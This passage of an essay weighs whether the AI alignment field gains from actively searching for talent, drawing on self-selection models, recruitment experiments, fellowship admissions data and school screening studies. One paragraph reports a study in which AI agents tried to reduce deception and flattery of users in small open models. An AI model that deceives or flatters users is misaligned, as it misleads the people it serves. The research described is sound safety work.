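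A recruiter who makes joining very attractive would weaken the filter. Suppose a high salary and a ready-made project raised the entry rate to 20% for people with drive and to 10% for the rest. The field would then gain 360 driven people and 720 others, so only a third of the newcomers would be driven. Employers could try to identify them by looking for persistence elsewhere, such as years spent on one hard problem for a doctorate, but someone who is driven to work on number theory may not be driven to work on AI.

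### The worry about dilution

The more attractive offer brings in 90 more driven people than simple exposure does, but also 540 more without much drive. Some people in the field fear that these less driven newcomers would gradually change what the field works on. Someone who joined for pay or prestige may, in good faith, choose problems that lead to publications and promotion. Ten years later they review papers, hire staff, advise funders and teach students what alignment research is.

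Mowshowitz thought that much of what people called safety work in 2022 made AI more capable. He therefore considered growing the field quite likely to do harm, unless it brought in people who understood the problem or would try to slow AI down. In *On AGI Ruin* he suggested that paying 25 people $200,000 each could be worse than doing nothing, while spending the same $5 million on one carefully chosen genius might at least do no damage. But he also saw a case for keeping geniuses away from AI, since they might discover how to make it more powerful, and said he didn't know which view was right.

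This is an argument for choosing people carefully, and it applies to an open online course at least as much as to approaching a few physicists. It is also an odd defence of self-selection, because the field that Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky criticised had grown mainly through volunteers. Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about many things, shared the complaint that people drift towards whatever research is most tractable, which sincere volunteers evidently do too.

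How much dilution matters depends on whether moderately motivated researchers do good or harm on average. If each driven researcher does one unit of good and each of the others does h units of harm, the more attractive offer is worthwhile only if 90 > 540h, or h < 1/6. If the others do even a little good on average, the larger intake is better, leaving aside its cost. In most sciences, it is implausible that people who came for a good salary do harm on average. It is more plausible in alignment, where a method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful and speed up its development. An employer can limit this risk by setting the topic, as a company does for its research teams. A funder has much less control over a newcomer working independently on a grant.

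### The Roy model of self-selection

The standard economic model of self-selection gives a less favorable picture of volunteers. In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy imagined a village where people live by hunting rabbits or fishing for trout. Rabbits are easy to catch, so the best hunter does only a little better than the worst, while trout are harder to catch, so skill matters more. Everyone chooses whichever occupation earns them more. In 1987 George Borjas used the same reasoning to ask whether migrants to the United States came from the more or less successful part of their home country's workforce.

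Entrants to a field are not necessarily good at it. They only expect to do better there than elsewhere, which may be because they would do badly elsewhere. Let a be the standard deviation of payoffs inside the field, b the standard deviation outside it, and r the correlation between a person's two payoffs. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the average inside payoff of those who enter differs from that of the whole population by:

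λ × (a² − rab) / d, where d = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

Here d is the standard deviation of the gap between a person's two payoffs. The factor λ is about 0.80 when the two options pay equally well on average, in which case half of people enter, and it rises as the share who enter falls. Because λ is always positive, whether entrants are above or below average depends on the expression in brackets. They are above average only if a², the variance of the inside payoff, is larger than rab, its covariance with the outside payoff.

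Suppose the correlation is 0.8, average payoffs are equal, and the standard deviations are 0.5 inside and 1 outside. The inside variance is then 0.25, the covariance is 0.4, and d, the standard deviation of the difference in payoffs, is about 0.67. Entrants are therefore 0.80 × (−0.15) / 0.67, or about 0.18, below the average. If the two standard deviations are reversed, the inside variance is 1 and entrants are about 0.71 above the average. Both effects are larger when few people enter.

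| Spread inside (a) | Spread outside (b) | Correlation (r) | Entrants' inside payoff relative to the average, if half enter | If about 2% enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.18 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.13 | +0.38 |

A non-profit institute that pays everyone on a narrow scale fits the first row if its staff could work in finance instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that it pays an average researcher $150,000 a year and an outstanding one $200,000, while a trading firm would pay them $300,000 and $1.5 million. The average researcher gives up $150,000 a year to work on alignment, and the outstanding one gives up $1.3 million. Neither would come if they cared only about money, and if both cared equally about the work, the institute would be more likely to get the average one.

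AI companies pay much more. Anthropic's residency should pay enough for many people in finance to afford the move. But the top of its range, $500,000 a year, is only about 1.4 times the bottom, and a trading firm that shares its profits with its best people can offer a far wider spread. Company shares may narrow this difference for permanent staff. The third row is probably closer to the choice between an alignment team and another research team at the same company, where pay scales are likely to be similar. Pay then has little effect on who chooses alignment, and people's interests and beliefs about AI matter more.

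For someone who mainly wants to do good, the payoff in the model is how much good they would do, not money. If talent is as heavy-tailed as 80,000 Hours thinks, this payoff varies enormously within the field. People who would be exceptional then have a much stronger reason to enter than people who would be mediocre, as in the second row, where volunteers are well above average. This may be the best theoretical argument for self-selection, but it depends on people knowing how good they would be. If very capable people tend to underrate themselves, some of the best will wrongly stay away.

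The model also assumes that everyone knows about both options. It can describe which of the 1,000 exposed people enter, but it doesn't apply to the 9,000 who have never compared alignment with another option.

### Experiments on pay and motivation

The outstanding researcher who gives up $1.3 million a year must care a great deal about the work. Ashraf and her colleagues used this idea to predict what happens when an employer offers better career prospects. Able people have good alternatives, so the most able applicants to a job with a social purpose will be those who care most about it. Better prospects attract even more able people, who also have to care a lot before they will apply. But among less able applicants, better prospects attract some who care less. The people hired will therefore be less motivated if the employer picks applicants at random, but not if it picks the most able.

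They tested this in 2010, when Zambia's government was recruiting two community health workers for each of 167 rural communities. They randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group asked people whether they wanted to serve their community, while posters in the other invited people to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed more senior jobs, such as nurse, that the role could lead to. The requirements were the same, and neither poster mentioned pay. The government received 2,457 applications, and 1,585 eligible people came to interviews.

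Everyone the government hired trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so that any later difference would come from who had applied rather than from what they hoped to gain. To check this, the researchers gave each worker 50 beans to divide among cards that described benefits of the job. On arrival, those who had seen the career poster put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the other group. After the training, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

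The career poster attracted applicants with better school exam results, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and 25% of them aimed for a higher-ranked post, compared with 19% in the other group. They scored slightly lower on concern for the community, though chance could explain the gap. The gap appeared only among lower-ranked applicants, as the model predicted, but the sample was too small to confirm this pattern. The local panels that chose the workers gave most weight to skills, so they mostly picked top-ranked applicants.

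Workers who had answered the career poster visited 29% more households than the others and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of children under five who were underweight was about 16% instead of 21%, though this last figure is less certain than the others. Ashraf and colleagues also found no difference in how many workers were still in the job after 18 months. The traits they had measured explained only 44% of the performance gap, so a selection panel working from exam results and questionnaires would have missed some of the differences between the two groups of applicants. This supports the idea that self-selection carries information, but it also shows that an employer can change who applies by changing a few lines of an advertisement.

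Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a recruitment drive for public posts in Mexico that randomised the salary announced at each site and, later, which applicants received an offer. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, the sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities. Applicants sat exams that measured their intelligence, personality and motivation. Dal Bó and colleagues found that higher salaries attracted people who scored better on intelligence and personality and were more inclined towards public service, with no sign of a loss of motivation. Raising the salary by 10% increased the supply of workers by roughly 20%. People were much less willing to accept posts that were far away or in worse-off municipalities, but higher pay partly made up for this.

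An experiment in Uganda had the opposite result. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, gave people different information about how much village health promoters were likely to earn working for BRAC, a development charity. The higher figure drew 36% more applicants, according to a summary of the paper. But people took high earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community, and those with the strongest social motivation, who tended to stay longest and perform best, were less likely to apply. The promoters also sold goods, so people had reason to wonder how charitable the job was. The Zambian career poster, by contrast, offered promotion within the public health service, which still meant treating patients.

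A mathematician may take a large salary from an AI company as proof that the company is serious about safety, or as a sign that the work is commercial and the talk of safety is for show. The Ugandan result suggests that recruiters who offer high salaries should be able to explain clearly how the work helps other people.

Ashraf and colleagues named three conditions under which they would expect a similar result elsewhere. The work must have a social benefit that everyone knows about, the people who select must be able to recognise ability, and ability must pay better outside the job than in it. Alignment only partly meets these conditions. Many researchers disagree about which alignment work is useful, and Yudkowsky would deny that funders can recognise who is good at it. The third condition probably holds for non-profits but is less certain at AI companies. If a company pays as much for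 ability as the alternatives do, able people may apply whether or not they care about the purpose of the work. The worry about motivation is therefore most plausible at the employers with the most money to spend on recruiting.

Dilution may also do more harm in research than in these jobs, because alignment researchers often choose their own problems, and someone who cares less may work just as hard on something useless. A health worker with little interest in the community still knows which children need vaccinating, and a supervisor can count the visits. None of the experiments measured whether less motivated people choose worse problems. In all three countries, people also still had to learn of a job and apply for it, so the results show how an offer changes the mix of applicants, not how well people do when an employer has sought them out.

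## The case that mentors and jobs are scarcer than entrants

An employer who attracts excellent people still has to find someone to supervise them. New researchers have to learn which problems are worth attempting and when to give one up, usually from someone with years of research experience. If the field has too few experienced researchers and too few jobs, another thousand capable candidates would mostly lengthen the wait for both.

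MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, heard much the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend look for people who need little help. Hiring the wrong person would do them serious harm, so they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A few larger organisations, however, had supervisors with time to spare but no permission to hire. MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and as a training organisation it benefits if people believe that employers need its fellows.

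### Applicants and places

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of its admissions data. Another 63 people were on the waiting list. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd gave the acceptance rate as 33% in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate fell even as MATS expanded. The summer 2026 round was its largest so far, with about 100 mentors, and it moved to three rounds a year in 2026.

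The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a remote, part-time programme, is easier to enter. It expected to take more than 200 people in autumn 2025. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. If SPAR took 200 people, these rates imply between about 600 and 1,500 applicants. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Mentors often had more strong applicants than places, so they rejected some people who were about as good as those they took.

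The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do four months of safety research with a mentor from the company. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those who finished went on to work there full-time. The program does not require a doctorate or experience in machine learning.

Jobs attract many applicants too. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), Siobhan Ball described applying for about 25 jobs at organisations connected with effective altruism, not all of them in AI safety. Most had 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200. A recruiter at 80,000 Hours replied that her five hiring rounds had each drawn between 91 and 137 people. Another commenter thought most of the 1,200 applications must have been careless or automated.

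Training places have also outgrown jobs. Kairos and Constellation, two AI safety training organisations, expected research fellowships to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is about ten times the field's yearly growth up to 2025, on McAleese's figures. Some fellows are students who work a few hours a week, some complete several fellowships, and some replace people who leave. But even if the field were growing twice as fast as McAleese's figures suggest, there would be four or five fellows for each additional job.

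### What became of MATS fellows

People who get into MATS seem to do much better than this ratio suggests. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier announcement, MATS put the figure at 80% for those who finished before 2025 and said 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. The later figure may be lower because jobs have become harder to find, or only because recent fellows have had less time to look.

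So for people good enough to get into MATS, the hardest step may be getting a place rather than finding work afterwards. Their later jobs don't show how much MATS helped them, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 18 chooses people who might well have found such work anyway. A fairer test would follow people who narrowly missed a place, such as the 63 on the waiting list. If most of them also entered the field, more places would add little. If most went back to other careers, the field is losing applicants who were nearly good enough, and it could keep them by adding places, without searching for anyone.

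In a survey of 123 former fellows, described in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, respondents credited MATS mainly with giving them connections and a stronger CV, rather than teaching them skills. The survey was voluntary, and such surveys tend to attract people who did well. But the finding fits what employers told MATS Research about trusting people they or their colleagues had worked with.

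Mentors may also be less scarce than the interviews suggest. Kidd said that MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, or may have worked on problems that MATS considered less useful. Others could perhaps have supervised someone if MATS had more money, offices and staff to support them. In that case, the shortage is partly of people who can run programmes.

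### Founders, managers and generalists

Kidd argues that founders and training programmes are the main limits on the field's growth, because someone who starts a research organisation creates jobs for many others. He thinks AI safety discourages founders by giving researchers more status, and often more pay, than them. He also thinks the sceptical, cautious temperament that makes people worry about AI differs from the temperament that makes people start companies. If he is right, a field that waits for worried people to volunteer will get few founders. Kidd has founded organisations himself, and he acknowledges this conflict of interest and that some of his claims lack firm evidence.

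One commenter with long experience of judging grant applications replied that the field doesn't need founders to grow, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind could "consume tons of talent", though the commenter thought this would often do harm. Someone who considers safety work at large AI companies useful will therefore see much more room for newcomers than someone who counts only jobs at independent organisations.

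Kairos and Constellation think generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers and chiefs of staff, are in shortest supply. They estimate that about seven fellowships train some 300 people a year for work other than research, compared with about 20 fellowships for researchers. Research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs may draw hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people who are competent, committed to the mission and know enough about AI safety. These estimates come from their own experience, other organisations they know and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Kairos and Constellation published the estimates in April 2026 to announce a residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

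Whether this shortage calls for active search depends on how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety to do the job. Kairos and Constellation think that a good programme manager needs to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. But several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that an experienced professional could learn enough for most such jobs in weeks, while good judgement takes years to develop. If they are right, AI safety organisations could approach managers in hospitals, charities or technology firms and teach them what they need to know, but hiring managers who insist on experience in AI safety would reject them.

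Kairos and Constellation say the field now gains less from additional researchers, "especially outside the top 10% of research talent". They don't say how much it would gain from another researcher in that top 10%.

### What a longer queue is worth

A queue of applicants shows that there are enough people to fill the places, but not that the best possible people have applied. One way to estimate what more applicants would add is to hold the number of places fixed and ask how good the successful applicants would be.

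Suppose a fellowship has 50 places and fills them with the applicants who score highest on its tests. The validity of the tests is the correlation between these scores and how well people later perform. If both follow a normal distribution, the average quality of those chosen, in standard deviations (SD) above the average applicant, is:

validity × (height of the normal curve at the cut-off / share accepted)

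With 500 applicants, the fellowship accepts 10%, and those accepted score an average of 1.755 SD above the applicant mean (the height of the normal curve at the 1.28 SD cut-off, 0.1755, divided by 0.10). With 2,000 applicants, it accepts 2.5%, and the average score of those accepted rises to 2.338 SD. Multiplying these scores by the validity of the selection process gives the average quality of those chosen. Four times as many applicants therefore raise average quality from 0.53 to 0.70 SD if validity is 0.3, and from 1.05 to 1.40 SD if it is 0.6.

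So more applicants help even when there are no more places, as long as the new applicants are as good on average as the old ones. The table relaxes this assumption. In it, the fellowship ranks all 2,000 people by the same scores, however they came to apply, and quality is measured relative to the average of the first 500.

| Applicants | Quality of the 50 chosen, validity 0.3 | Quality of the 50 chosen, validity 0.6 |
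|---|---|---|
| First 500 only | 0.53 SD | 1.05 SD |
| 1,500 more, on average half an SD weaker | 0.36 SD | 1.09 SD |
| 1,500 more, equally good on average | 0.70 SD | 1.40 SD |
| 1,500 more, on average half an SD stronger | 1.11 SD | 1.82 SD |

An advertising campaign that attracts weaker applicants can make the intake worse, because poor tests let some of them take places from better people. At a test validity of 0.3, this happens once the newcomers are about a quarter of a standard deviation weaker on average. Finding stronger applicants helps far more than just adding applicants. The claim that entrants are not scarce is therefore a stronger argument against general publicity than against approaching people who have already shown exceptional ability.

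Better tests may help more than extra applicants. Doubling the tests' validity from 0.3 to 0.6 with the original 500 applicants raises average quality from 0.53 to 1.05, three times the gain from quadrupling the number of applicants. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as current fellowships do. These trials would produce less finished research.

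The two validities are realistic guesses. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive rounds. Taking square roots gives correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. With only 55 to 67 fellows in each round, some of this fit is probably luck. On the other hand, MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, who differ less from one another than applicants do, and this tends to lower the correlation. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors rated them afterwards, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

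A longer queue may also make tests less reliable. The commenter who disagreed with Kidd warned that when a field rejects many people who badly want to enter, some of them learn to imitate what selectors look for. If quadrupling the queue cut validity from 0.6 to 0.45, the drop would cancel the gain from having more applicants. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards every year and felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them.

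The commenter also thought that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker, and that half of fellows could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was wrong, and that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had steadily risen. The later analysis of MATS data supports neither view, since average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. But if mentors compare fellows with others in the same round, ratings could stay flat even as fellows improved. The number of MATS applicants more than doubled in three rounds, from 878 to 2,210, but the ratings stop before the largest intake, so they can't yet show whether having the most applicants produced better fellows.

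Employers behave as if small differences between good candidates matter. In a survey mentioned in the discussion of Ball's post, leaders of effective altruism organisations put the median difference in value between their first and second choices at $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball gave these figures little weight because only seven people had answered. Another commenter doubted that a hiring process can identify the best candidate so precisely, and suggested that running the same round five times might produce three or four different winners. That is a good reason to distrust the dollar figures, but the calculation above concerns the average of 50 people, so it doesn't depend on finding the single best one.

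### Looking for too many skills at once

John Wentworth argued in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) that a much larger pool of applicants helps less when a job requires many different skills. If half of all people are good enough at mathematics and half write well enough, and the two skills are unrelated, only a quarter meet both requirements. Each further requirement of this kind halves the number again, so *k* requirements leave one person in 2 to the power *k*. With about 33 such requirements, roughly one person in ten billion would qualify. A stricter requirement, such as being among the top 1 in 32 writers, shrinks the pool as much as five of the easier ones.

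If each requirement halves the pool, a fellowship with 50 places and 500 applicants can impose three requirements and have about 62 people left. With 2,000 applicants, it can impose five and have the same number left. Quadrupling the number of applicants therefore allows only two more requirements.

With training, the time needed to learn several skills adds up instead of multiplying, so someone who needs a year for each of three skills can learn all three in three years. Wentworth concludes that a field working on a very hard problem has to train people, since nobody may already have every skill. He admits that schools and employers are not very good at training, because they need a test to know whether it works, and once they have one, it is usually cheaper to use it to select people.

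He acknowledges that his numbers exaggerate the problem to the extent that skills are correlated. Someone who is excellent at mathematics is more likely than average to be good at programming, so fewer candidates drop out at each step. A LessWrong user who reviewed the essay suggested a compromise of selecting for whatever is rarest and hardest to teach, and training people in the rest. Wentworth's later proposal to recruit people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc fits this well, because they would already know the mathematics and could learn about alignment afterwards. But somebody has to teach them, so this approach also depends on mentors.

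### Automation and the time left

AI could relieve the shortage of researchers by doing some of their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The researchers could already measure these failures, so the agents could check whether a method had worked.

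AI has done worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best model was only modestly ahead of chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The test is too small to rank the models precisely, but the results give no sign that their judgement is improving as fast as their ability to run experiments.

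This difference matches what employers told MATS Research. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people who could choose good problems, judge results and direct AI systems. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. Automation may therefore make the shortage of mentors worse. Senior researchers can now spend their spare time directing AI agents, which need less patience than students and produce results sooner.

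The commenter who guessed that half of new entrants would never catch up with AI gave a similar reason, that mentors and collaborators gain little from working with someone who can't contribute, so that person gets fewer chances to improve. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and thought that a newcomer who knew little about safety could soon lose even the job of managing AI agents to another agent. They conceded that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications.

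The Anthropic Fellows Program offers some support for the reply that newcomers can become useful within a year. More than 65% of its fellows have published work from the four-month fellowship, including *TASTE*. But Anthropic chooses people who can already do research, and a published paper is not necessarily a valuable contribution. The evidence shows that well-chosen newcomers can contribute quickly, but it doesn't show that most people who take an introductory course will.

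Timelines matter most for schemes that look for gifted schoolchildren. A participant in the same discussion thought that short timelines were a reason for some caution about recruiting in high schools, while another replied that even high-school students sometimes do useful work in less than a year. Whether those who take longer will be ready in time depends on how soon AI makes new human researchers unnecessary. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, a postdoc who needs one year of preparation has a 90% chance of being ready in time, and a 14-year-old who needs eight years has a 43% chance. A recruiter should then prefer the 14-year-old only if they would be at least twice as valuable once trained. If the yearly chance is 25%, their chances of being ready are 75% and 10%, and the 14-year-old would have to be more than seven times as valuable.

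On either assumption, if time is short, the field should look first among people who have nearly finished their training, such as doctoral students, postdocs and working engineers. Summer programmes for teenagers could still be worthwhile if they are cheap, or if they find the few who can contribute while still at school.

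## How many capable people never come forward

Actively searching for talent only makes sense if some capable people would not otherwise apply. Nobody has counted them for alignment, but economists have counted similar students in American schools, where authorities sometimes start testing everyone after years of relying on volunteers or referrals.

Suppose 1,000 students pass a voluntary test one year. The next year the state makes everyone take it, and 1,250 pass. If the two year groups are equally able and the pass mark stays the same, about 250 students in the first year, or 20% of those who could have passed, never took the test. Surveys of entrants miss these people, but this method estimates their number without anyone having to find them. The estimate can be wrong if something else changed at the same time, so researchers also adjust for trends or look at schools that kept the old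 rules.

### A compulsory college test in Michigan

Nearly all selective American colleges used to require a score on one of two entrance exams, the ACT or the SAT. Students in Michigan had to register for one, pay for it and get to a test centre at the weekend. In 2007 the state began giving the ACT to all eleventh-graders in public schools, free and during school hours. Hyman (2017) found in *ACT for All* that for every ten poor students who had scored well enough for college under the voluntary system, another five would have done so but had taken neither exam, which means that system had missed a third of the qualified poor students.

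The loss was smaller among students of all incomes combined. In Education Next's *ACT/SAT for All*, the economist Susan Dynarski uses Hyman's results to report that the compulsory test revealed 230 more high scorers for every 1,000 already known, so the voluntary system had missed about 19% of high scorers. High scorers were those who got at least 20 on the ACT, a modest bar given the national average of 21.

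Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, used the same reform to estimate how the absent students would have scored. They adjusted for differences in background between the year groups, then subtracted the number of students who got each score before the reform from the number who got it afterwards. They estimated that 24% of the absent students would have beaten the median volunteer. Before the reform, 64% of students who finished high school had taken a test, and afterwards 98.5% did. So out of every 100 students, about 32 volunteers scored above that median and about eight absentees would have. The voluntary system therefore again missed about a fifth of the students who could score that high.

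The volunteers were on average about a quarter of a standard deviation better than students overall, so self-selection carried some information about ability. But small obstacles also kept people away. Garlick and Hyman found that students were about eight percentage points less likely to take the test if severe weather had hit the area around their test centre just before two of the test dates. Bad weather and distance from a test centre had little relation to how well students did in other exams. Dynarski cites a study of Boston school-leavers in which few of the poor students who didn't go to college had decided against it. More often, they had missed a deadline, filled in a form wrongly or failed to take a required class.

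### Screening every child in a Florida district

Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a programme for gifted children in a large Florida district, which Education Next identifies as Broward County. State law required an IQ of at least 130, or 116 for children who were poor or still learning English. Until spring 2005, parents and teachers put forward most candidates. The district then began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test that took less than an hour, and it referred the high scorers for a full IQ test. The IQ thresholds stayed the same.

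The share of third-graders in the programme rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. After adjusting for an earlier upward trend, Card and Giuliano attribute 1.5 percentage points of the rise to the screening. Comparing the district with similar schools elsewhere in Florida gave almost the same estimate, 1.6 points. Referral alone would therefore have missed about 27% of the children who qualified.

Most of the missed children were disadvantaged. Among poor children and English learners, the share in the programme rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. Screening accounted for about 2.5 points of that rise, so referral alone would have missed nearly 60% of those who qualified. Among other children, it would have missed about 9%, which could be due to chance. Only 29% of the newly found children had parents who spoke mainly English, compared with 74% of those whom parents and teachers had been referring.

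Among disadvantaged children, those newly found had about the same average IQ as those who had been referred, around 124. A fifth of them scored at least 130, enough to qualify under the stricter standard. But their reading and mathematics scores were about a third of a standard deviation lower than those of the referred children. Card and Giuliano think parents and teachers often failed to recognise the potential of children whose schoolwork was unremarkable.

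Personal recommendations, which bring MATS many of its applicants, could have a similar weakness. Friends in the field are more likely to recommend someone who argues well about AI than a quiet statistician who has never mentioned the subject.

After screening began, 6.4% of the disadvantaged pupils had a qualifying IQ, but only 4.3% were in the programme by the end of third grade. The final decision also drew on the views of parents and teachers. The district later ran short of money, cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the gifted share had fallen back to its level before screening. Fewer IQ tests may explain part of the fall, but there is no sign that several years of screening had taught adults to spot these children without it.

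This was one district with unusually strict IQ rules, so the exact share may differ elsewhere, but the general pattern has turned up in other places. Dynarski says compulsory college tests in Maine, Illinois and Colorado also revealed many able students. *Detection of High Abilities*, a more recent study of universal screening, found substantially more able pupils, including girls, than nomination appears to find.

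### Top scorers in mathematics contests

Both of these bars are far below what alignment research is likely to require. The American Mathematics Competitions measure much rarer ability. About 100,000 students at some 3,000 high schools took the AMC 12, the test for the oldest students, in 2007. A score of 100 is about as hard to get as a perfect score on the mathematics SAT, which about 1% of SAT takers achieve. A score of 120 puts a student well above the 99.9th percentile.

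Ellison and Swanson (2016), in *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?*, argue that when a school offers the AMC 12, few students who could score 120 fail to enter, because hardly anyone gets that good at school mathematics without an interest in contests. All 30 students honoured in a separate Georgia contest had also taken the AMC 12. So had 17 of the 20 winners in Massachusetts, and the other three had taken a version for younger students. Ellison and Swanson estimate that for every 100 students who scored 120, at most 10 to 20 others could have done so but didn't enter. On that estimate, voluntary entry missed at most 9% to 17% of the qualified students at these schools.

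However, only about a tenth of American high schools offered the contest. Those schools probably had about half of the country's high-achieving students, so the other half could not take it at their own school. Among students this able, attending a school that didn't offer the contest seems to have been a much more common reason for not taking part than choosing not to enter.

| Setting | Who had to act | Share of qualified people missed |
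|---|---|---|
| Michigan college test, all students | Student | 19% |
| Michigan college test, poor students | Student | About a third |
| Florida gifted programme, all pupils | Parent or teacher | 27% |
| Florida gifted programme, poor pupils and English learners | Parent or teacher | Nearly 60% |
| Mathematics contest, score of 120, schools that offer it | Student | At most 9–17% |

Results also varied widely among schools that did offer the contest. Ellison and Swanson compared 1,984 non-selective public schools without special mathematics programmes. They predicted how many students at each school would score 100 from its size and the income, education and ethnicity of the people it served. About 32% of schools produced top scorers at less than half the expected rate, 11% at more than twice that rate, and 1% at more than five times that rate. Vestavia Hills, a high school in Alabama,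 had 19 top scorers, compared with a predicted 1.6.

Perfect SAT scores cluster in particular schools much less than top contest scores do, which suggests that the contest clusters aren't just the result of parents of gifted children moving to certain districts. Only 0.02% of schools produced perfect SAT scores at more than five times the expected rate. The differences between schools in contest results also mostly lasted from 2003 to 2007, by which time the students had changed. Among the 20 schools that most exceeded their predicted results, eight had a mathematics teacher with a reputation beyond the school, compared with none of 20 similar schools. This comparison is weak evidence, because Ellison and Swanson found the teachers through Google and Wikipedia, and a teacher can become well known because the school wins contests.

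Their estimates give a rough idea of how much talent the less successful schools lose. Their model multiplies each school's expected number of top scorers by a factor that averages 1 and has a variance of 0.73. For perfect SAT scores, the variance is 0.23. Subtracting this leaves about 0.50 that is probably not due to students' backgrounds. If every school with a factor below 1 rose to 1, the schools as a whole would have about 27% more students scoring 100. For a score of 120, the increase would be nearly 50%, although that estimate is much less precise. The loss may be even greater for girls. In an earlier paper, *The Gender Gap in Secondary School Mathematics at High Achievement Levels*, Ellison and Swanson found that the highest-scoring girls came from a very small set of elite schools. They took this to suggest that almost all girls who could reach that level don't.

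Testing everyone now would not find these lost students, because they never learned the mathematics and would not score 120. Searching among adults can find only people who have already developed their ability. The Michigan and Florida studies measure this developed but hidden talent, while the contest results suggest that much more talent never develops.

### What AI researchers know about safety

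The people in these studies mostly missed out on opportunities that they or their teachers knew about, such as college in Michigan and the gifted programme in Florida. Many people who could do alignment research have had no contact with the field, so the share it misses could be much higher than a fifth or a third.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, Severin Field found that many had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, although they were highly skilled in machine learning and ought to be among the people most exposed to those ideas. Those who knew least about the ideas were also the least worried about a catastrophe.

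People who favour active search could take this as a sign that researchers would care more if someone explained the problem to them. But researchers who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and those who think the danger far-fetched have little reason to. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. If the second is mostly right, many of the experts unfamiliar with safety would listen to the arguments and then continue their current work.

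People can also know the ideas without having had enough contact with the field to consider a career in it. Larger surveys help even less. AI Impacts, for example, has surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, about topics such as when AI will exceed human performance. Their forecasts don't show how many of them have considered working on alignment.

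### What publicity has changed

Far more people have heard about the dangers of AI than a few years ago, as the reach of Jacob Coxon's post suggests. But publicity has probably done much less to show people how they could work on the problem, and many mathematicians still don't know how they could help.

Computer science students show clearer signs of exposure to AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told the magazine that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was not short of students.

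Exposure alone may not explain a twentyfold rise. If one in ten capable people had been exposed at the start, exposure could have grown at most tenfold, so exposed people must also have become at least twice as likely to apply. Better pay, or more confidence that the field offers a career, could have had that effect. Some of the growth must also come from repeat applicants and from people who are not capable of the work. Even so, the share of computer science students who know about the field has very likely risen a great deal. Active search is probably more useful now among mathematicians, physicists and people in mid-career, who are less likely to have a classmate applying to MATS.

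### People who know the field and stay away

Some capable people already know about the field and dislike what they have seen. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Someone who reacts this way does not need another introduction to the subject, and an enthusiastic stranger could make them more suspicious.

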